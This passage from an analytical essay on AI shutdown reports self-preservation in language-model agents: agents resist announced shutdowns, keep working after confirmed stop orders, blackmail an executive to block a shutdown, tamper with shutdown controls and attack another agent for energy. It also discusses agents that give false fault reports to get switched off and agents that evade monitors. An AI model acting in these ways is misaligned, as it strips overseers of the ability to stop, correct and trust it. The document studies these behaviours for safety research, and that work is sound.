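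*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that moral theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when it is uncertain whether such a reason applies. The robot can illustrate all three problems. The priority almost never applies if only damage to the switch that is certain counts, and the robot never works if every risk counts. If the robot ignores small differences in risk, its preferences can be circular. For example, suppose it ignores differences below 0.07 percentage points and has three plans, with switches that are 99.95, 99.90 and 99.85 percent reliable and yields of one, two and three steps of work. It prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third.

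A fixed threshold avoids the circle. If any plan with a reliability of at least 99.9 percent is good enough, all three comparisons use the same standard, and a plan that meets it gains nothing from further inspections. But a robot that accepts a 0.1 percent risk on every shift has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in a thousand shifts. Whether a plan meets the threshold therefore depends on whether the designer measures reliability per step, per shift or per year. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses this kind of problem as partition sensitivity.

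The philosopher Martin Smith would set the threshold by how abnormal a possibility is rather than how improbable, but a designer would then have to specify what is normal for a receiver. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) also defends strict priorities, arguing that they can give satisfactory guidance under risk.

Another reply is to choose a top goal on which many actions tie. Nayebi's switch head gives its best score, 0, to any action that leaves the switch as it would otherwise have been, but this also discourages repairs. A yes-or-no requirement works better. If the receiver counts as working whenever the robot has serviced it in the last twenty steps, a second inspection in that time doesn't improve the score, so the robot can return to its task.

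This also means the robot needs to consider only faults that might occur before the next service, so the designer can choose a service interval that keeps the risk acceptably low. The risk still accumulates over the robot's lifetime, but the robot no longer has to reduce it to zero.

Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar paralysis in a robot that ranks "do not kill" above fetching coffee. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive to get the coffee. They think a shutdown order is easier to put first because it is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a qualified pilot stands ready to take over from an autopilot. Their argument is convincing for obeying an order that has already been given, but keeping the shutdown switch working is a matter of degree, so that requirement still needs a threshold.

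### Agents that want to be switched off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI the sole final goal of being shut down. Its designers would put obstacles between the AI and that goal, then remove them once it had done something useful. Negative rewards can also make an agent prefer being off, as in the earlier AIXI result, but here the designers make shutdown the goal directly.

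Goldstein and Robinson see three advantages in giving an AI the goal of shutting down. Shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips may keep recounting them as a precaution, but an agent that has shut down cannot go on taking precautions. The goal can also act as a tripwire. For example, if the off button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, an AI that learns to break codes will use that ability to switch itself off.

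Suppose the operator promises to switch off the small robot after it has done twelve steps of work at cell 3. Starting at the charger with a full battery, the robot can reach shutdown in 33 steps. It recharges twice, then finishes at cell 3 with 1 unit left, too little to return to the charger. It maintains itself only until it has done the work required for shutdown. If a flat battery also counts as being shut down, the robot can skip the work and drain its battery in ten steps.

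The robot could also get itself switched off in one step by falsely reporting "casing cracked". Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because of this kind of manipulation. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such an agent fails safely, since it ends up switched off and its designers can try again with better obstacles. They also suggest a "slow shutdown" for agents that misbehave, where the designers cut the agent's computing power to just above the level that counts as off. If the robot had to wait 40 steps after a false report, doing the work would be quicker. But the operator would have to recognize the report as false, because a delay after every shutdown would leave lying 32 steps faster than working.

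They acknowledge that an agent seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defenses against being permanently disabled. An agent might also learn to value pressing the shutdown button rather than being off, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. A shutdown-seeking agent might also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it would not be corrigible in the wider sense.

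In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests making shutdown an AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with the off button just outside the inner one. The inner sandbox would be weak enough that an AI with any dangerous ability could open it. For example, solving a puzzle about what people are thinking would open it, and an AI should be able to do that before it can manipulate people.

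Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following this method would never build a dangerous AI. The proof requires four assumptions: for every dangerous ability, some weaker level is enough to open the inner sandbox; developers test an AI at such a level before building a dangerous one; that AI presses the button immediately; and the developers then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and notes that people might keep making the inner sandbox harder to escape instead of stopping.

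The AI might also waste effort trying to escape, or people might come to depend on it before it found a way to switch itself off. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never. For an agent meant to keep itself running, a sudden self-shutdown would violate the maintenance requirement, even if it were safe.

Shutdown-seeking agents meet the ranking requirement easily, but they have a direct incentive to violate the non-influence requirement. They would satisfy Thorstad's weaker version of that requirement, which bans only preventing a shutdown request.

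Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes an agent that attaches no value to its own survival and may not treat "I continue to exist" as a variable in its plans. Mao worries that a capable agent would reintroduce the variable under another name, such as "task continuity" or "operational integrity". One suggested remedy is to ban every variable that changes with the agent's operational status. This would include the small robot's battery charge, so the robot could no longer plan to recharge. Mao also accepts that the agent may resist an unjustified shutdown when staying on serves its goal better, but the ranking requirement forbids such resistance.

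### A kernel with a strict order inside it

A designer can use the viability kernel to keep the small robot running without rewarding survival, and a strict priority order to choose among the actions the kernel permits. The following design combines them.

It starts from the earlier specification with authorized shutdown as the target. K also requires the robot to have serviced its receiver within the last twenty steps and to have sent every scheduled report truthfully. Where the regulation map permits several actions, the robot compares them in this order:

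1. If someone has ordered a stop and the machine needs time to stop safely, it chooses the action that gets it to the stopping place soonest.
2. Otherwise, it chooses the action that does most for its work, valued as if no stop order would ever come.
3. If actions are still tied, it continues what it is doing.

The second rule uses utility indifference. By itself, that method let the robot neglect its receiver and, at a discount factor of 0.9, run its battery flat. Here the map forbids both. If servicing the receiver takes one step and uses no battery charge, it lengthens the usual circuit from twelve steps to thirteen and reduces the share of time the robot spends working from 25 to 23 percent. The robot can't service the receiver only on every second circuit, because the 25 steps between services would be too long a gap.

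| Requirement | How the design addresses it | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | The map always leaves enough charge to get home | The energy figures are right and the charger works |
| Stopping | The button cuts the power, and the map keeps the receiver in service | The hardware works and the robot can't block the signal |
| Ranking | Both running and authorized shutdown count as success, and work gives no reason to avoid an order | The model recognizes every authorized way to stop the robot |
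| Non-influence | The map forbids tampering and false reports, and work gives no reason to seek or avoid an order | K lists every kind of tampering, and the value of work ignores stop orders completely |

The design meets the first three requirements under these assumptions. It meets the non-influence requirement only in that the robot has no incentive to influence the order. The robot might still work behind a metal cabinet that happens to block the signal, or take a shortcut that it knows will make the operator stop it. Ruling out such effects would require the comparison with a twin robot and a model of the operator, described earlier.

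The requirements can also conflict. If the receiver needed servicing every seven steps, the robot could stay at the charger forever but could never work at cell 3, because the trip, one step of work and the next service take eight steps.

If the receiver can fail at random despite servicing, no running state guarantees a working receiver, so the kernel contains no running states. The operator can solve this with a standing order to stop whenever the receiver fails through no action or neglect of the robot's, which makes such a stop authorized. If the chance of failure were 1 in 1,000 per step, the robot would run for about 1,000 steps on average before stopping. The cause of each failure would have to go into a record that the robot can't alter. Otherwise, the robot could break its own receiver to switch itself off.

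The robot may also end up outside the kernel because its model was wrong, as when a worn bearing leaves it unable to get home from cell 3. A correct map then permits no action, so the designer needs a second strict order for what to give up in an emergency. The robot should give up its work before its charge, and its charge before its ability to receive a stop order. At cell 3, it would report the fault and use its remaining charge to keep the receiver on while it waits for help. This requires a waiting mode, which the small robot doesn't have.

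## How current AI agents respond to shutdown orders

The small robot's designer can write down its constraint set and check every state, but nobody can do this for an agent built on a large language model, because its behavior comes from training. Researchers instead give such agents shutdown orders in test scenarios and count how often they comply. Most of these tests measure the stopping requirement, and a few measure non-influence. None measures the ranking requirement directly, because researchers can only infer an agent's ranking from its behavior.

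### Math problems and an announced shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) asked thirteen language models to solve math problems one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

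These runs provide little evidence about the four requirements, because the user had asked for solutions and nobody had told the models that the shutdown took priority. Adding an instruction to comply turned the runs into a test of the stopping requirement. Resistance then fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 percent when the instructions explained that it should accept shutdown even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2 percent when they said that shutdown took priority over literally everything else. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports about 90 percent for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions, so secondary accounts of this model disagree.

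Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, ran a similar experiment on three models. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the instructions also explained that the models could shut down by continuing to request problems. The models still complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced. They also complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers.

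Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. Their results count against the idea that these models value survival for its own sake, since such a model should resist most when threatened with deletion. But the results are compatible with instrumental self-preservation. A model that resists while it has problems left to solve, and complies once it has none, behaves much like the small robot that earns reward only for work. The clearer instruction seems to have worked by specifying which goal came first.

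Chin reports that Palisade's models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. This could be a sign that they valued survival, but a model that never runs again also loses any later chance to finish its task.

### Orders that an agent can check

A model may ignore a stop message because it resists shutdown or because it treats the message as possibly fake. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities by letting the agent check whether a request is authorized. They cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, insert a shutdown request and have a model respond. The model's instructions identify a trusted operator by a cryptographic key. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first request a check of the message's signature.

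The study tested seven models on 150 recordings, 50 from each of three sources. Each model received six different shutdown requests at each of ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. Two sources were the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks). The third, SWE-chat, contains real developers' sessions with a coding assistant. A response counted as non-compliance if the model postponed or refused the shutdown, or issued more commands for its task.

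Overall non-compliance was 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model in a single setting, at 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent.

In a smaller set of trials, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and all mention of a trusted operator. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5 percent and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 percent. However, these results count every failure to stop as non-compliance, while the main results left out responses in which the model neither stopped nor continued the task. The table below counts those responses as failures in both sets, because they don't meet the stopping requirement either. The last column comes from a further test without the check, in which a shutdown request appeared inside a file or query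 result that the model read during its task.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped on a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
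| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check the order. DeepSeek did much worse, mainly because a fifth of its responses neither stopped nor continued the task. The extra commands may have caused these responses.

An agent that stops on a planted order fails the maintenance requirement, because the order didn't come from anyone entitled to stop it. Biyani and colleagues see a trade-off: when agents can't verify an order's source, those that obey genuine orders most reliably also tend to obey planted ones. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine order but stopped on most of the planted ones, while Qwen did the reverse.

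The trade-off is weaker than this suggests, though. All the planted orders used the same wording, an emergency halt requested by a human overseer. When the same request arrived in the ordinary way, also without a check, Kimi and DeepSeek always stopped and Fable 5 stopped 96 percent of the time. But these three models stopped for few of the planted orders, so they seem to take some account of where an order appears.

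The main trials don't show whether the signature check protects an agent from forgeries, because every shutdown order in them was genuine. A model could get a perfect score by obeying every order. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in nearly every trial but confirmed the signature in only 7 to 23 percent of them, depending on the setting. Testing whether agents use the check well would require orders with invalid signatures.

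### Why agents carried on

Some models failed to comply even after the check confirmed the order. These cases made up 25 percent of non-compliance on SWE-bench, 11 percent on Terminal-Bench and 61 percent on SWE-chat. The SWE-chat share is high partly because models confirmed most orders there. The published figures imply non-compliance rates of about 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1 percent in the three settings after confirmation, compared with about 2, 6 and 2 percent without it. But the models chose whether to check, so the difference doesn't show that checking made them more compliant.

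These trials come closest to testing the ranking requirement when an agent refuses a confirmed shutdown order, because the order's authority is no longer in doubt. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, explaining that it had finished a fix but not submitted it. An agent that met the ranking requirement would have stopped and left the fix unsubmitted.

Other cases look more like slips. On SWE-chat, in 18.5 percent of the non-compliant responses with a classified reason, the model said it would comply but used the command for postponing shutdown. For the plainest request, which told the model to stop now, the figure was 46 percent.

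Biyani and colleagues used a separate AI model to classify the reasons given. The most common ones, as percentages of the classified non-compliant responses, were:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

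The pattern of non-compliance gives some support to both suspicion and unfinished work as explanations, though a stated reason need not be the real cause. Most of the suspicious responses on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, and few of them used the check that could have resolved the suspicion. Qwen's non-compliance there fell from 21.6 percent for orders in the first tenth of a recording to 2.9 percent in the last tenth, largely because it expressed suspicion less often. On SWE-bench, the overall rate rose from 0.3 to 1.2 percent between the first and last tenths, as more models replied that they were nearly done.

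In all three settings, agents were least likely to disobey the request that said the task had been canceled. This fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding, since a canceled task leaves nothing to finish. A warning that the agent had used 95 percent of its budget sometimes backfired. Kimi responded to one such order by deciding to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models kept issuing commands for the task rather than postponing or refusing the shutdown. An operator who counted only explicit refusals would therefore miss most of the failures.

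These rates may not carry over to agents in ordinary use. The trials blocked all task commands, and a model that chose to stop ended only its part in a replayed recording. The models may also have recognized the trials as tests. Two other AI models rated how much each transcript looked like a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark transcripts averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. This favors the SWE-chat results as a guide to ordinary use, although the ratings don't measure whether the tested models recognized the trials as tests.

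Compliance can also vary widely between models from the same company. In an additional test of 19 models, which used a plain stop request and no signature check, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply on 44 percent of the coding tasks and its Opus 5 on none.

### Acting before the order arrives

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their trials. Tests of the non-influence requirement have to give the agent a chance to interfere before any shutdown request.

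Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested how 16 models responded to a planned shutdown. Each model worked for a fictional company and learned from company emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive canceled the shutdown.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, review this experiment and other studies available by August 2025. They judge it "weakly plausible" evidence of self-preservation, which rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behavior. The scenario left a harmful act as the model's only way to preserve its goal, so it may have tested problem-solving rather than self-preservation. Some models also reasoned about what was good for the company, and others may have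 been playing a role.

These confounds matter more for explaining the behavior than for classifying it. A model that uses blackmail to prevent its shutdown violates the non-influence requirement whether it acts for the company or for itself. But a scenario with no harmless alternative is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in practice.

Chin reports that training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced Claude's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in a later test. Newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original scenario. However, Claude had blackmailed much more often when its reasoning treated the scenario as real, so a low rate in a well-known test offers only limited reassurance.

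*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests ten models in less dramatic situations. The models were given seven office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. Two of the tasks involve an approaching shutdown. In one, a cost-control system is about to end a training run that the agent has to preserve. In the other, the virtual machine the agent is working on is about to close. In both, the agent can ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls.

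Across all seven tasks, models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Blocking the approved procedure raised the number of runs with the shortcut from 4 to 37 out of 210, but describing the task as critical had no effect. When the shortcut was permitted, models took it less often if it didn't help with the task, as would be expected if they were acting to complete the task.

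The tasks test only part of the non-influence requirement. As worded, the requirement forbids requesting an extension, because that is an attempt to make a shutdown less likely, but the approved procedure in the tasks includes such requests. An operator would probably want to allow them, since they leave the decision with a person.

Hudson's grid-world experiment shows that an agent can obey every shutdown signal it receives and still prevent signals from being sent. To reach its goal, the agent has to cross a square that may send a shutdown signal, but it can first press a button that disables the square. Agents trained with Hudson's method usually behaved as intended. Agents with a built-in rule to accept every signal almost never did, because the rule didn't stop them from disabling the square. The language models trained with DReST also had a chance to influence their shutdown, and still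 assigned a substantial probability to doing so.

The four requirements don't cover interference with another agent's shutdown. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be generally averse to harming other agents. Such an aversion would matter to an operator who uses one agent to supervise or shut down another.

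### Agents that have to keep themselves running

None of the agents in these tests had to find energy or repair itself. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world where they did need energy. Each agent lived on a 30-by-30 grid, spent 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay put, and died when its energy reached 0. The prompts described the world and the available actions but didn't tell the agents to survive, yet the agents found and collected energy.

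In one experiment, researchers told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models tested always complied. When the route crossed lethal poison, compliance fell to 33 percent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100 percent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An order to fetch treasure is not an authorized shutdown, so an agent that refuses to walk into poison to carry it out is meeting the maintenance requirement. The small robot's regulation map would likewise rule out a job that left the robot unable to recharge. Masumori and Ikegami, however, present the agents' refusals as putting survival ahead of the task.

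In a more worrying experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent when the prompt called the situation a game. The maintenance requirement doesn't forbid such attacks, because it places no limit on what an agent may do to others to stay operational.

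Neither the simulation nor BioBlue, which tested whether language models could keep quantities within limits, included an authorized shutdown. No published test seems to require an agent both to maintain itself and to accept an authorized shutdown. The small robot's world would be enough for such a test. A language model could control the robot while researchers sent genuine and forged stop orders at random times and separately counted flat batteries, ignored orders and disabled receivers. The most informative orders would arrive when the robot was low on charge and heading home, because obeying them would mean abandoning the recharging that it should otherwise never skip.
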